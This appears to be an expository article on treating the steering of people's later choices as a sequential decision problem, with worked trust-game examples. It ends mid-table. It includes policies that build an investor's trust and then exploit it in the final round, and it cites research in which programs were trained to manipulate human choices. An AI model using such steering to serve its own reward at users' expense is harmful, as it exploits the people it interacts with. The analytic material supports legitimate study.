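# Why steering a person's future choices is a sequential decision problem

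## Bandits, sequential decisions and the trust task

Steering a person means choosing an action partly for its effect on what that person will choose later. A shop does this when it sells a first order at a loss to bring the customer back, and a parent does it by keeping a small promise so that a child will believe a bigger one. The theory of steering comes from decision theory, game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. Researchers in all three fields treat steering as a sequential decision problem, in which an action changes the situation for later actions.

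A sequential decision problem is easily confused with one in which every round stands alone. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to influence people in three laboratory tasks. In one, people picked between two squares on a screen. In another, the trust task, they exchanged money with a partner over ten rounds. The paper calls the trust task a sequential decision problem and contrasts it with "the bandit setting" of the squares. That contrast is partly right and partly misleading, and explaining which part is which requires some vocabulary.

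### Rewards, policies and horizons

The agent is the party that steers, the person is the party whose later choices are at stake, and a round is one exchange between them. In each round the agent takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the round went by the agent's own goal, which might be clicks, profit or a patient's blood pressure. The person may also benefit from the round, but that benefit is a separate quantity, and the agent's reward need not include it.

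A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A simple example is "show the football story to anyone who arrives from the sports page". A policy can also choose at random, with a set probability for each action.

The horizon is either the number of rounds that remain or the number that the agent takes into account, and the two can differ. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) modelled players of the ten-round trust task as planning zero, two or seven rounds ahead. A myopic agent plans zero rounds ahead and maximizes only the current round's reward, while a far-sighted agent maximizes the total over the remaining rounds.

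If an interaction has no fixed end, that total can grow without limit, and the usual remedy is discounting. The agent multiplies the next round's reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the reward after that by γ², and so on, so that distant rewards count for little. γ can be read as impatience. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as the probability that there will be another round, which suits dealings with people better. The interaction then lasts 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average, or ten rounds for γ = 0.9. With γ = 0 the agent is myopic and considers only the current round's reward.

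### The bandit problem

Bandit problems are named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay differently, and has to find out which to play. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which an agent has K options, called arms, and T rounds. Each arm gives a random reward, with fixed odds that the agent does not know at the start. In each round the agent picks an arm and sees its reward, but not what the other arms would have given.

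A news site that picks a headline for each visitor has a bandit problem, in which the headlines are the arms and a click is the reward. Another of Slivkins's examples is a shop that quotes a price to each new customer, who buys or doesn't and then "leaves forever". The leaving matters because if the customer came back a week later and remembered the price, today's quote would affect next week's sale, and the shop would no longer have a bandit problem.

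In a bandit problem, no choice changes the rewards the arms will give later. People sometimes call bandits one-shot decisions, which is accurate only in that sense, since a bandit can run for millions of rounds.

The agent's knowledge does carry over from one round to the next. Suppose arm A always yields a reward of 6, and the agent knows it. Arm B yields either 10 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability, so a single try is worth 5 on average. With one round to play, A is better. With two rounds, playing A twice yields 12. Trying B first yields 5 on average, and the agent can then stay with B if it yielded 10 or switch to A if it didn't, so the second round is worth 8 on average (half the time 10, half the time 6), for a total of 13. Giving up some reward now to learn which arm is best is called exploration, and it is why the number of rounds matters in a bandit. The agent's choices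 don't affect what the arms yield, so once it knows all the arms, the best policy is to pick the best one every time, however many rounds remain.

In a contextual bandit, the agent observes a context before each choice. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses web advertising as an example. The context is the page a user is looking at, and the action is the ad to show there. An ad for saucepans may do well on a recipe page and badly on a page about football, so the agent needs a policy that chooses an ad based on the page. But the ad doesn't affect which page comes up next.

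Gazi and colleagues follow a common convention in classing the contextual bandit as a problem with a horizon of 1. This convention is probably one source of the "one-shot" confusion. The horizon here is how far the consequences of an action reach, so the advertiser still has a full day of page views to deal with.

Whether the assumption holds for people depends largely on whether the agent makes more than one decision about the same person. An adaptive clinical trial moves new patients toward the treatment that has done better so far. Each decision concerns a different patient, and Gazi and colleagues accept the bandit model as the usual one. They contrast this with HeartSteps, a phone-based program that repeatedly decides whether to send the same user a suggestion to walk. Poorly delivered suggestions can make a user give up on such an app, which ends all future rewards. They write that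 a contextual bandit is unlikely to be the right description of such systems.

### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

The standard model for problems in which actions do have later effects is the Markov decision process. It has four ingredients:

- a set of states, where a state is a description of the present situation
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s
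- rewards r(s, a)

"Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that helps to predict what follows. An analyst can always satisfy this condition by treating the whole history as the state, but the number of states then becomes enormous.

A family with a fishing pond faces a small sequential decision problem. The pond is either full or thin. If the family fishes a full pond heavily, it gets 10 fish and the pond is thin next season. If it fishes lightly, it gets 6 and the pond stays full. If the family fishes a thin pond, it gets 2 fish and the pond stays thin. If it leaves a thin pond alone for a season, the pond fills up again.

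We can find the best policy by working backwards from the last season. The family then has no later catch to protect, so it takes as many fish as it can, which is 10 from a full pond or 2 from a thin one. With two seasons left and a full pond, heavy fishing brings 10 fish now and 2 later, for a total of 12, while light fishing brings 6 now and 10 later, for a total of 16. We repeat this comparison for each earlier season, using the totals already worked out.

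| Seasons left, pond full | Total if the family fishes heavily now | Total if it fishes lightly now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 6 + 16 = 22 |
| 4 | 10 + 16 = 26 | 6 + 22 = 28 |

So the family should fish lightly until the final season and then heavily. The best action changes with the number of seasons left, even though the pond is equally full each time. A myopic family, which takes the larger catch every season, gets 10 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 16 fish over four seasons instead of 28.

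The Bellman equation states the same calculation in general form. Write $V_n(s)$ for the most that the agent can expect from state s with n rounds left, and set $V_0(s) = 0$. Then

$$V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{n-1}(s') \Big].$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states, and the best action is the one with the highest value. The table uses γ = 1. For a problem with no fixed end, the same equation holds without the subscripts. If the family expects each season to be followed by another with probability γ, light fishing is the best policy whenever γ is above two thirds, and below that another season is not likely enough to justify saving fish.

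*Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) describes a bandit as a degenerate Markov decision process with a single state. Every action leads back to that state, so the future term in the equation is the same for all actions and cannot affect which one is best. In a contextual bandit the context varies, but the action doesn't affect the probabilities of the next context, so the future term is again the same for every action. An agent that knows the payoffs can therefore be myopic in either kind of bandit without losing anything.

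If the agent doesn't yet know the payoffs, we can treat its beliefs about them as the state. Trying arm B then does change the state, so exploration is itself a sequential decision problem. This is still usually called a bandit, because trying an arm changes the agent's beliefs but not the outside world.

### The bandit problem and the bandit task

Psychologists also use "bandit" for a type of experiment. In a two-armed bandit task, a person repeatedly picks one of two options and sees whether it gives a reward. In a 2024 study, *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes*, 153 people played a similar task with four cards, two of which the computer offered in each round. Each card's chance of giving a reward drifted in a random walk. The drift made the task harder but did not depend on which cards people picked, so the task was still a bandit problem.

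In the two-square task of Dezfouli and colleagues, a program decided in each round which squares would give a reward, aiming to get the person to pick one particular square as often as possible. A reward in round 5 affects what the person picks in round 6 and for some time after that, so the program had a sequential decision problem even though the person was doing a bandit task. Dezfouli and colleagues make this point when they introduce their general method.

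The person and the program can thus face different problems. If the program had fixed all the payoffs in advance, the person, but not the program, would have faced a bandit, with payoffs that varied over time but didn't depend on the person's choices. In the actual experiment, the program set later payoffs based on each person's earlier choices, so strictly speaking the person didn't face a bandit either.

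The program had to plan ahead in both tasks, so the paper's contrast between the trust task and "the bandit setting" goes too far if it is read as a statement about the program's own problem. The tasks do differ in the way the paper describes just before drawing the contrast, which concerns the number of rounds left. A partner who only wants money has no reason to pay anything back in the last round, and people who see this coming grow cautious.

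### The trust task

The trust task has two players, an investor and a trustee, and ten rounds. At the start of each round, the investor receives 20 units of money and sends the trustee any amount from 0 to 20. The experimenter triples this amount before it reaches the trustee, who then returns any part of the tripled sum and keeps the rest. The experimenter adds nothing to the returned amount. Both players know all of these rules, as *Biosensor Approach to Psychopathology Classification* (Koshelev, Lohrenz and colleagues, 2010) notes. The paper analysed 287 pairs of players to see whether the investor's behaviour revealed a psychiatric disorder in the trustee.

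If the investor sends x units and the trustee returns a fraction f of the tripled sum, the earnings for the round are

- investor: 20 − x + 3xf
- trustee: 3x − 3xf

Suppose the investor sends 10 units, which are tripled to 30. If the trustee returns 10, both players end up with 20. If the trustee returns nothing, the investor ends up with 10 and the trustee with 30. The investor profits from sending money only when more than a third of the tripled sum comes back. Each unit sent adds two to the pair's joint earnings, however much the trustee returns. Over ten rounds, their joint earnings can range from 200 units, if the investor sends nothing, to 600, if the investor sends everything.

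Game theorists call this a repeated game. The same players play the same basic game repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before, and each player's result is the sum over the rounds. Unlike the environment in a Markov decision process, which follows fixed rules, the other player makes decisions to pursue its own goals. An agent that can predict how the other player will respond can still treat the game as a Markov decision process by including the other player's memory in the state.

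A trust task is more than a bandit only if the partner responds to what the investor does. The partners in *Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment* did not. Its 28 participants invested up to $10 at a time with partners or slot machines, and the researchers matched the returns of the two, so both versions were the same bandit problem. People still behaved differently. On average, they invested $7.12 with the most generous partner and $6.43 with the equivalent machine, but only $1.71 with the stingiest partner and $2.71 with its equivalent. A task called a trust game may therefore be a bandit, and the investor may not treat it as one.

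In the ten-round task, money does not link one round to the next, because the investor gets a fresh 20 units each time and nobody can invest earlier winnings. Hula and colleagues prove that, as a result, a trustee gains nothing by planning ahead if the trustee assumes that the investor forms no beliefs about the trustee and that no repayment will change how the investor plays. This holds even with nine rounds still to come. Planning helps only if the investor remembers how the trustee behaved and invests accordingly.

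## How a person's memory links one round to the next

Each repayment changes the investor's memory of how the trustee has behaved, and that memory influences how much she sends next. To include this effect in a calculation, we need a compact description of her memory.

### From history to state

By the last round of the trust task, an investor has completed nine exchanges, and in principle her next choice can depend on all of them. Hula and colleagues sort investments and repayments into five levels each. That makes 21 possible exchanges per round, since an investment of nothing leaves nothing to repay. Nine rounds therefore have 21⁹, or about 794 billion, possible histories, and no experiment could measure what investors do after each one.

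Most differences between these histories don't matter. Let x be a summary of the history, where two histories have the same x if the investor would respond the same way to everything that could follow. For an investor who reacts only to the last repayment, x is that repayment. For one who goes by the average, x is the average so far and the number of rounds played. We also include in x the investment she has just made, because the trustee sees it before deciding. People aren't fully predictable, so the agent's action a moves her from x to a new state x′ with probability P(x′ | x, a).

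Hula and colleagues prove that the order of past exchanges is irrelevant for one kind of investor. This investor tries to work out how fair-minded the trustee is, and assumes that the trustee neither learns about her nor plans ahead. Each exchange is then evidence about the trustee, and the same evidence supports the same conclusion in any order. Ignoring order reduces the 794 billion histories to about 10 million.

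Models fitted to human choices shrink the record of past rounds much further. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a neural network, the learner model, to predict what people would choose. After each round, the network updates a short list of numbers using the old list, the person's last choice and its outcome. It then uses the new list to compute the probability of each possible next choice. This list serves as x, and it has only three numbers for the trust task and ten for the two-square task (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*). George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, fitted similar networks to human choices in a bandit task and a reaction task, and a list of four numbers performed best in all 25 of their checks on held-out data.

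The network is built so that its later choices depend on the past only through this list. For the person it models, the list is an approximation. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor when an agent pushes people into situations missing from the data.

### What an action is worth

With n rounds left, the value of taking action a in state x is

$$Q_n(x,a) = r(x,a) + \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, V_{n-1}(x').$$

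This is the earlier Bellman equation, written for a single action and without discounting. All steering works through the second term, the value to the agent of the person's next state.

Suppose action a pays more now than action b. Then b is still the better choice if

$$\sum_{x'} \big[P(x' \mid x,b) - P(x' \mid x,a)\big]\, V_{n-1}(x') \;>\; r(x,a) - r(x,b).$$

The left side is what the agent gains later by putting the person in a different state, and the right side is what it gives up today.

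If the agent's action does not influence the next state, then P(x′ | x, a) and P(x′ | x, b) are equal, so the left side is zero and no sacrifice is worth making. So if P(x′ | x, a) is the same for every action a in every state x, the myopic action is optimal in every state, however many rounds are left. The state can still change for other reasons. For example, a person may be tired in the evening whatever the agent did in the morning. The agent should adapt to that, but it does not need to plan ahead.

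*Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2018) shows that in a contextual bandit, where the next context depends on neither the action nor the present context, the best and worst contexts differ in value by at most one round's reward. A mistake therefore loses reward only in the round in which the agent makes it, whereas in a general Markov decision process a single mistake can lead to a long run of bad states. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes a Markov decision process as a sequence of contextual bandits in which earlier states and actions determine the context. When the agent deals with one person repeatedly, the person's memory is part of that context.

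An agent's actions can change a person's state a great deal without making planning useful, because the myopic action, the one with the highest immediate reward, may still be the best one. For example, if each day's clearest explanation also best prepares the pupil for later lessons, a teacher who thinks only about the current day will do as well as one who plans the whole term. Planning changes what the agent does only when the myopic action leads to a worse state later than another action would.

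Designers often don't know whether their problem is a bandit or a sequential one. Zanette and Brunskill give the example of an engineer building a product recommender who can't tell whether its recommendations change what customers will want later. Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a wrong assumption about this can keep an algorithm from ever finding the best policy, even with unlimited data. An algorithm that treats a sequential problem as a bandit has this limitation because it can't represent the later effects of its actions.

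The opposite mistake mainly slows learning, and the slowdown can be small. Zanette and Brunskill slightly modified an existing algorithm for Markov decision processes and proved that, over a long enough run, it learns a contextual bandit about as efficiently as an algorithm designed for one. Zhang and colleagues instead built an algorithm that tests, as data come in, whether actions affect later states. In their simulations, it did better than general algorithms on bandit problems and still found the best policy on other problems. If only the agent's reward matters, an engineer in doubt should therefore allow for later effects, though the customers might not want that.

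### A wary and a trusting investor

In a small version of the trust task, the investor has only two states. She sends 4 units when she is wary and all 20 when she is trusting. The amount is tripled, so the trustee receives 12 or 60 units, and either keeps everything or returns a third. The investor is trusting in the next round if the trustee returns a third, and wary if the trustee keeps everything. She starts out wary, and the trustee knows all of this.

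Returning a third costs the trustee 4 units when the investor is wary, leaving 8 instead of 12, and 20 units when the investor is trusting, leaving 40 instead of 60. A myopic trustee would therefore never repay. We find the best policy by working backwards from the last round, as with the fishing pond. Each entry below is the trustee's earnings in the current round plus the best total from the state that follows.

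| Rounds left | Wary, keep all | Wary, return a third | Trusting, keep all | Trusting, return a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **12** | 8 | **60** | 40 |
| 2 | 12 + 12 = 24 | 8 + 60 = **68** | 60 + 12 = 72 | 40 + 60 = **100** |
| 3 | 12 + 68 = 80 | 8 + 100 = **108** | 60 + 68 = 128 | 40 + 100 = **140** |
| 4 | 12 + 108 = 120 | 8 + 140 = **148** | 60 + 108 = 168 | 40 + 140 = **180** |
| … | … | … | … | … |
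| 10 | 12 + 348 = 360 | 8 + 380 = **388** | 60 + 348 = 408 | 40 + 380 = **420** |

The bold figures mark the better action. The trustee should return a third in every round except the last, and then keep everything.

In the table, a trusting investor is worth 48 units more to the trustee than a wary one when one round remains (60 against 12). When two or more rounds remain, the difference is 32, because the trustee could win back a wary investor with a single repayment and would lose only one round of large investments. Both differences exceed the cost of a repayment, which is at most 20 units. After the last round, whether the investor is trusting or wary no longer affects the trustee's earnings, so even a sacrifice of 4 units is too much.

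Over ten rounds, four policies give these totals:

| Trustee's policy | Trustee earns | Investor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never repay | 120 | 160 |
| Repay when she is wary, keep all when she is trusting | 340 | 100 |
| Always repay a third | 368 | 200 |
| Repay a third until the last round, then keep all | 388 | 180 |

The second policy wins her trust in one round and cheats her in the next. It earns the trustee nearly three times as much as never repaying, and it is the worst of the four for her. It earns less than steady repayment because a trusting investor here sends five times as much as a wary one, so each lapse costs the trustee a lot. In a game of four or more rounds, steady repayment up to the last round is the best policy only if she sends at least twice as much when trusting as when wary.

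The investor would have had 200 units if she had kept her money in every round. Under the trustee's best policy, she ends up with 180. For nine rounds the trustee repays a third of the tripled sum, which only returns what she put in, and keeps the whole gain. In the last round the trustee keeps her stake as well.

A trustee who looks just one round ahead would repay in every round but the last, as the row for two rounds shows. But people can go wrong even in problems this simple. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their partner was a computer that would cooperate until the student defected once, and would then defect for good. The students knew this rule, so the partner's memory had two known states, like our investor's. Only 1–3%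 of students played exactly as rational choice theory predicts, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. The table therefore gives the trustee's best policy, which a human trustee may not follow.

### When the trustee cannot change the investor

If the investor had no memory of earlier rounds, the trustee would have no reason to repay her. Suppose she tosses a coin each round to decide between sending 4 and sending 20 units. The trustee then averages 36 units a round by keeping everything, and any repayment is a loss.

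The general version is the planning theorem of Hula and colleagues above. It requires the trustee to believe that the investor doesn't learn about the trustee and that no repayment can change what kind of investor she is. It also requires that both players see every move, that the investor moves first, and that her investment alone determines how much the trustee has to divide.

The proof follows the myopic condition, with the investment as the state. The trustee's next round depends only on the next investment. A trustee with these beliefs assigns the same probabilities to the possible next investments whatever they repay today. The future term is therefore the same for every repayment and doesn't affect which one is best.

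But the trustee's beliefs can be false. A purely selfish trustee who held them while facing our wary-or-trusting investor would keep everything for ten rounds and earn 120 instead of 388.

A trustee who doesn't plan ahead may still repay the investor. In the model of Hula and colleagues, players can feel guilt about earning more than their partner. At the strongest level of guilt, a trustee who considers only the current round and receives 30 units from an investment of 10 will return 10, which leaves both players with 20. A single generous repayment is therefore weak evidence that the trustee is steering the investor. Repayments that vary with the number of rounds left, or with how much the investor's trust needs repair, are stronger evidence.

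The assumption that no repayment can change an investor is doubtful for real people. Three years later, Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018) dropped it in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*. They studied data from 93 pairs. All the investors were healthy, and 55 of the trustees had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves sudden breaks in relationships. The earlier type of model could not account for some of these breaks. In one pair, the investor sent nothing after each of two poor repayments, but when the researchers simulated that pair, investment fell to zero in only 11% and 13.5% of runs.

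The new model adds an irritation level between 0 and 1. It starts at 0, rises by a fixed step when the partner's move is worse than expected, and falls by the same step when it is better. The more irritated players are, the more often they act without guilt, planning or regard for what they have learned about the partner. With this addition, investment fell to zero at the same two points in 43% and 53% of simulated runs.

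Irritation also makes the order of events matter. Suppose an investor with a step of 0.5 starts calm, with irritation at 0. A poor repayment followed by a good one raises her irritation to 0.5 and then returns it to 0. A good repayment followed by a poor one leaves it at 0.5, because the good repayment couldn't lower it below 0. A trustee should treat her differently after each history, even though both contain the same repayments.

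The 2018 paper by Hula and colleagues also simulates what happens when a trustee overlooks this. The researchers forced a poor repayment in round 2. A trustee who knew that investors can become irritated noticed the small investment that followed, repaid more than the investor expected, and restored cooperation. An otherwise identical trustee who was unaware of irritation missed the chance. The investor became fully irritated, investments stayed low, and both players earned far less than they could have.

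### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the trustee has known exactly what state the investor is in, but a real trustee sees only the money the investor sends. The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but don't fully reveal it.

The agent then keeps a belief b, which gives a probability for each state the person might be in. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

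$$b'(x') \;\propto\; P(o \mid x',a) \sum_x P(x' \mid x,a)\, b(x).$$

The sum predicts how the action has changed the person, and the factor in front corrects the prediction in light of what the agent has just seen. The belief now plays the part that x played before, and the Bellman equation applies to it:

$$V_n(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_x b(x)\, r(x,a) + \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V_{n-1}(b') \Big].$$

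An action can now have later benefits by putting the person in a better state or by helping the agent learn what state she is in.

We can see both in the example. Suppose the investor sends 4 units in the first round and the trustee isn't sure that repaying her will raise later investments. With probability p, she is the investor already described, who becomes trusting after a repayment. Otherwise she sends 4 units every round, whatever the trustee does. If the trustee keeps everything, both kinds of investor send 4 again and the trustee learns nothing. If the trustee returns a third, at a cost of 4 units, the next investment reveals which kind she is. If she sends 20, the trustee continues as in the table, and if she sends 4, the trustee never repays again.

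With ten rounds left, trying a repayment earns 8 + 380p + 108(1 − p) units, compared with 120 for keeping everything. The trial is worthwhile if p is above 1/68 (about 1.5%). With only two rounds left, p has to be above 1/12 (about 8%). This is exploration, as in the bandit with arms A and B, except that the repayment that tests the investor also wins her over.

Guennouni, Dupret and colleagues (2026), in *(Re)building Cooperation*, fitted a model of an investor with three hidden states (low, medium and high trust) to the choices of human investors. Each state has its own distribution of investments, and the chance of moving to another state depends on how much the investor gained or lost in the previous round. The model is similar to our two-state investor, but noisier.

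In Guennouni and colleagues' experiment, people did the steering and a program was their partner. The 318 participants played the trustee in two games of 15 rounds, with the program as the investor. Late in each game, the program was set to send just 2 units, usually while its trust was medium or high. Between the games, half of the participants read that punishing a low investment can make the other player trust them even less. In the second game, this group returned 47.4% of what they received, compared with 41.4% in the control group, and the program sent them more in response. The researchers caution that some participants may simply have followed the advice, so the result doesn't prove that they were reasoning about the investor's state.

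In a related experiment, reported in *Impact of Latent State Cues on Behavior in Repeated Games*, Guennouni and Speekenbrink showed human trustees "emotion" cues to the hidden state of a similar computer investor. The trustees cooperated more when they had the cues, and kept up some of the cooperative patterns after the cues were gone. This fits the idea that uncertainty about a partner's state makes people less likely to repair trust, although the cues may also have made the program seem more human.

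### Three links between rounds

Memory is one of several things that can tie rounds together, and an interaction may have more than one of them.

Because the person has memory, the agent's action changes x, and x changes what the person does next. Everything in the trust example comes from this link, including the last-round theft. The investor doesn't know that the game is about to end, and sends 20 units in round ten as trustingly as in round nine.

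A shared budget is a second link between rounds. Suppose a shop has one voucher left and two customers still to come, who will never meet or return. The voucher would bring in 5 extra from the first customer and 8 from the second. A myopic shop, which considers only the current customer, gives it to the first and earns 3 less than if it had saved it for the second. Neither customer remembers anything, so only the shop's stock links the rounds, and the state has to include the number of vouchers left.

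Third, the person anticipates the end. Her choice may depend on the number of rounds left as well as on x, because she foresees what the agent will do when it has nothing more to gain from her. *Multi-Round Trust Game Quantifies Inter-Individual Differences in Social Exchange* describes how investors who plan further ahead can protect themselves, because they realise that a trustee may cooperate early to exploit a good reputation later. In *It takes two*, a study of adolescents, investments rose until about the middle of the game and then fell. The researchers attribute the fall to players anticipating defection near the end.

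The paper by Dezfouli and colleagues treats the agent's problem as sequential in every task, yet contrasts the trust task with the bandit setting. These claims are compatible because they depend on different links between rounds. The problem is sequential in every task because the person's memory links the rounds, in the two-square task as much as in the trust task. The contrast comes from the person's expectation of the end.

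In the third task, called go/no-go, people press a key when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one. The agent decides when the rare shapes appear.

| Task | Person's memory | Shared budget | Person's expectation of the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | Yes, past rewards influence later choices | Yes, a fixed number of rewards for each square | Little reason for one |
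| Go/no-go | Yes, rare shapes in quick succession keep people alert | Yes, a fixed number of rare shapes | Little reason for one |
| Trust task | Yes, past repayments influence later investments | No, each repayment comes out of that round's money | Yes |

The information that Dezfouli and colleagues gave their agents matches the first two columns. In the two-square task, the agent received the learner model's x, the trial number and a count of the rewards it had already assigned to each square. In the trust task, it received x, the latest investment and the round number, but no count. The go/no-go agent received the trial number and a count but no x, so it had to rely on how people respond on average. Its problem was still sequential, because each rare shape it used early left one fewer for later.

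All three agents thus had to plan, and all three needed to know how far along the task was. The trust task differs from the bandit setting in that the number of rounds left also matters to the person. An investor, unlike someone choosing between two squares, has a reason to become cautious as the end approaches.

It is less clear how much of that caution the trained trustee could have taken into account. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model for this task on data from people whose partner repaid at random, and they do not list the round number among the model's inputs. The model could have tracked the approaching end only by counting rounds within its three numbers, which also had to hold everything it retained about the repayments.

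## Why a bandit algorithm misjudges a person who reacts

A bandit algorithm credits each reward to the action it took in the same round. If the person remembers earlier actions, part of that reward is due to them. Suppose a trustee facing the wary-or-trusting investor tosses a coin each round to decide between keeping everything and returning a third. The investor is then trusting about half the time, whatever the trustee does in that round. Keeping therefore earns 36 units on average and returning a third earns 24, so keeping looks 50% better. But a trustee who always keeps everything earns 12 a round, while one who always returns a third earns 40 a round from the second round on.

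A biased coin gives the same result. If the trustee repays with probability p, keeping averages 12 + 48p and returning a third averages 8 + 32p, so keeping looks 1.5 times as good for every p. As the algorithm acts on this comparison and repays less often, both averages fall but their ratio doesn't change, so the comparison doesn't show that the algorithm is causing the decline.

Our investor is hypothetical, but the assumption that each option has a fixed average reward can fail with real people too. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), 78 online workers rated the same 50 comics from five series on a nine-point scale. Forty of them read the series in rotation, while the other 38 read ten comics from one series before moving on to the next. Average ratings differed between the groups for three of the five series, by up to 0.57 points.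 People who read comics daily rated every series higher in long runs, while those who read comics less often rated every series higher in rotation. Memory of earlier comics may not fully explain these differences, because the order also changed how late in the session each series appeared.

### Two ways to measure regret

Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the shortfall between what it earned and what some benchmark would have earned. The usual benchmark is the best single action, chosen with hindsight and held for all T rounds. Write $a_t$ for the agent's action in round t and $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ for the reward, which may depend on everything the agent has done so far. Standard regret, or external regret, is

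$$R_{\text{std}} = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y) - r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) \,\big].$$

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret instead:

$$R_{\text{pol}} = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y,\dots,y) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

If the agent chooses at random, both formulas use expected rewards.

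The formulas differ in the history that the person reacts to. Standard regret assumes that she would have behaved exactly as she did even if the agent had collected the reward for y instead. Arora and colleagues write that the agent would have to "secretly play" a different sequence, which is impossible. Policy regret assumes that she sees y from the first round and responds to it. If past actions don't affect rewards, the two are equal, so standard regret is a sound measure in a true bandit problem.

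In the ten-round trust example, the fixed actions are keeping everything and returning a third. If the investments stay the same, keeping everything always earns more, so it is the benchmark for standard regret. The benchmark for policy regret is returning a third in every round, which earns 368.

| Trustee's policy | Earns | Keeping everything from the same investments | Standard regret | Policy regret |
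|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never repay | 120 | 120 | 0 | 248 |
| Repay when she is wary, keep all when she is trusting | 340 | 360 | 20 | 28 |
| Always repay a third | 368 | 552 | 184 | 0 |
| Repay a third until the last round, then keep all | 388 | 552 | 164 | −20 |

Standard regret here is the money the trustee paid back, which for a steady repayer is 4 units in the first round and 20 in each of the other nine. An algorithm can bring it to zero only by repaying nothing. But a trustee could not earn the 552 units that way, because an investor whose trustee kept everything would never have sent 20 units.

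Arora and colleagues warn that an algorithm can achieve low standard regret by making the alternatives it is compared with seem worse. The trustee who never repays does this unintentionally. The investor stays wary and sends little, and no other action could have earned the trustee more from the amounts she sent.

The same thing happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each player gets 0.2 a round when both defect. If both players keep their standard regret low, their average play converges to mutual defection. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, get 0.6 a round. Their standard regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would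 have given each player more every round.

Policy regret also has a weakness, because it compares the agent only with the best fixed action. The best policy here changes its action in the last round, which explains the −20 in the table. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) gives a more extreme case with two options, each of which adds a loss of 1 if the agent chooses it twice in a row and no loss otherwise. An agent that always chooses the same option loses T − 1 and has zero policy regret, even though it would have lost nothing by alternating.

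They therefore study complete policy regret, which uses the best possible sequence of actions as its benchmark. In the trust example, the best sequence yields 388 units, so steady repayment has a regret of 20 and never repaying has a regret of 268. This benchmark is much harder to match. If a person, like a combination lock, responded only to one particular sequence of m actions, finding it could take about 2^m rounds.

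### Why adding the state as context does not help

Telling the algorithm whether the investor is wary or trusting doesn't fix the problem. The algorithm is then a contextual bandit, which learns what each action earns on average in each state. These averages are correct, and keeping earns more in both states, so the algorithm keeps everything and the investor stays wary.

The averages leave out the value of the next state. A contextual bandit algorithm accounts for a trusting investor being more profitable, but not for the effect of its own actions on her trust.

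Giving the algorithm the investor's state as context can even make its choices worse. An algorithm that doesn't know the state, but happens to stick with each action for a long time, earns about 40 units a round from repaying and about 12 from keeping, which is the right comparison. Once it is given the state, it compares the two actions only within that state, where keeping always earns more.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

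Repeating an action can reveal its longer-term effect, but no bandit algorithm always finds the best fixed action in the end. Arora and colleagues proved in 2012 that none can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every "adaptive adversary". Sublinear means that regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The adversary needn't be hostile, and can be any rule, fixed in advance, that sets each reward based on the agent's actions so far.

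For the proof, let y be the action that a given algorithm is most likely to choose first, and let p be the probability that it does. From round 2 on, the opponent gives a reward of 0 in every round if the first action was y, and 1 in every round if it wasn't. On average, the algorithm loses p(T − 1) compared with choosing some other action throughout. With two actions, p is at least a half. The algorithm can't recover by learning, because its first action fixes all later rewards. Its standard regret is still zero, because all actions give the same reward within each round.

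A HeartSteps user who gives up on the app after one badly timed message comes close to being such an opponent.

### Holding an action for a block of rounds

The guarantee becomes possible if the opponent's memory is bounded. An opponent has memory m if the reward depends only on the agent's current action and the m actions before it. Our investor has m = 1. Arora and colleagues showed how to adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm to such an opponent. The agent divides the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and repeats one action throughout each block. The algorithm then treats each block as a single round whose reward is the block's average.

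In the trust example, only the first round of a block reflects what the trustee did in the previous block. The later rounds show what the investor does when the trustee repeats the current action. The table gives the trustee's average earnings per round.

| Block length | Keep all, after a block of repaying | Keep all, after a block of keeping | Return a third, after a block of repaying | Return a third, after a block of keeping |
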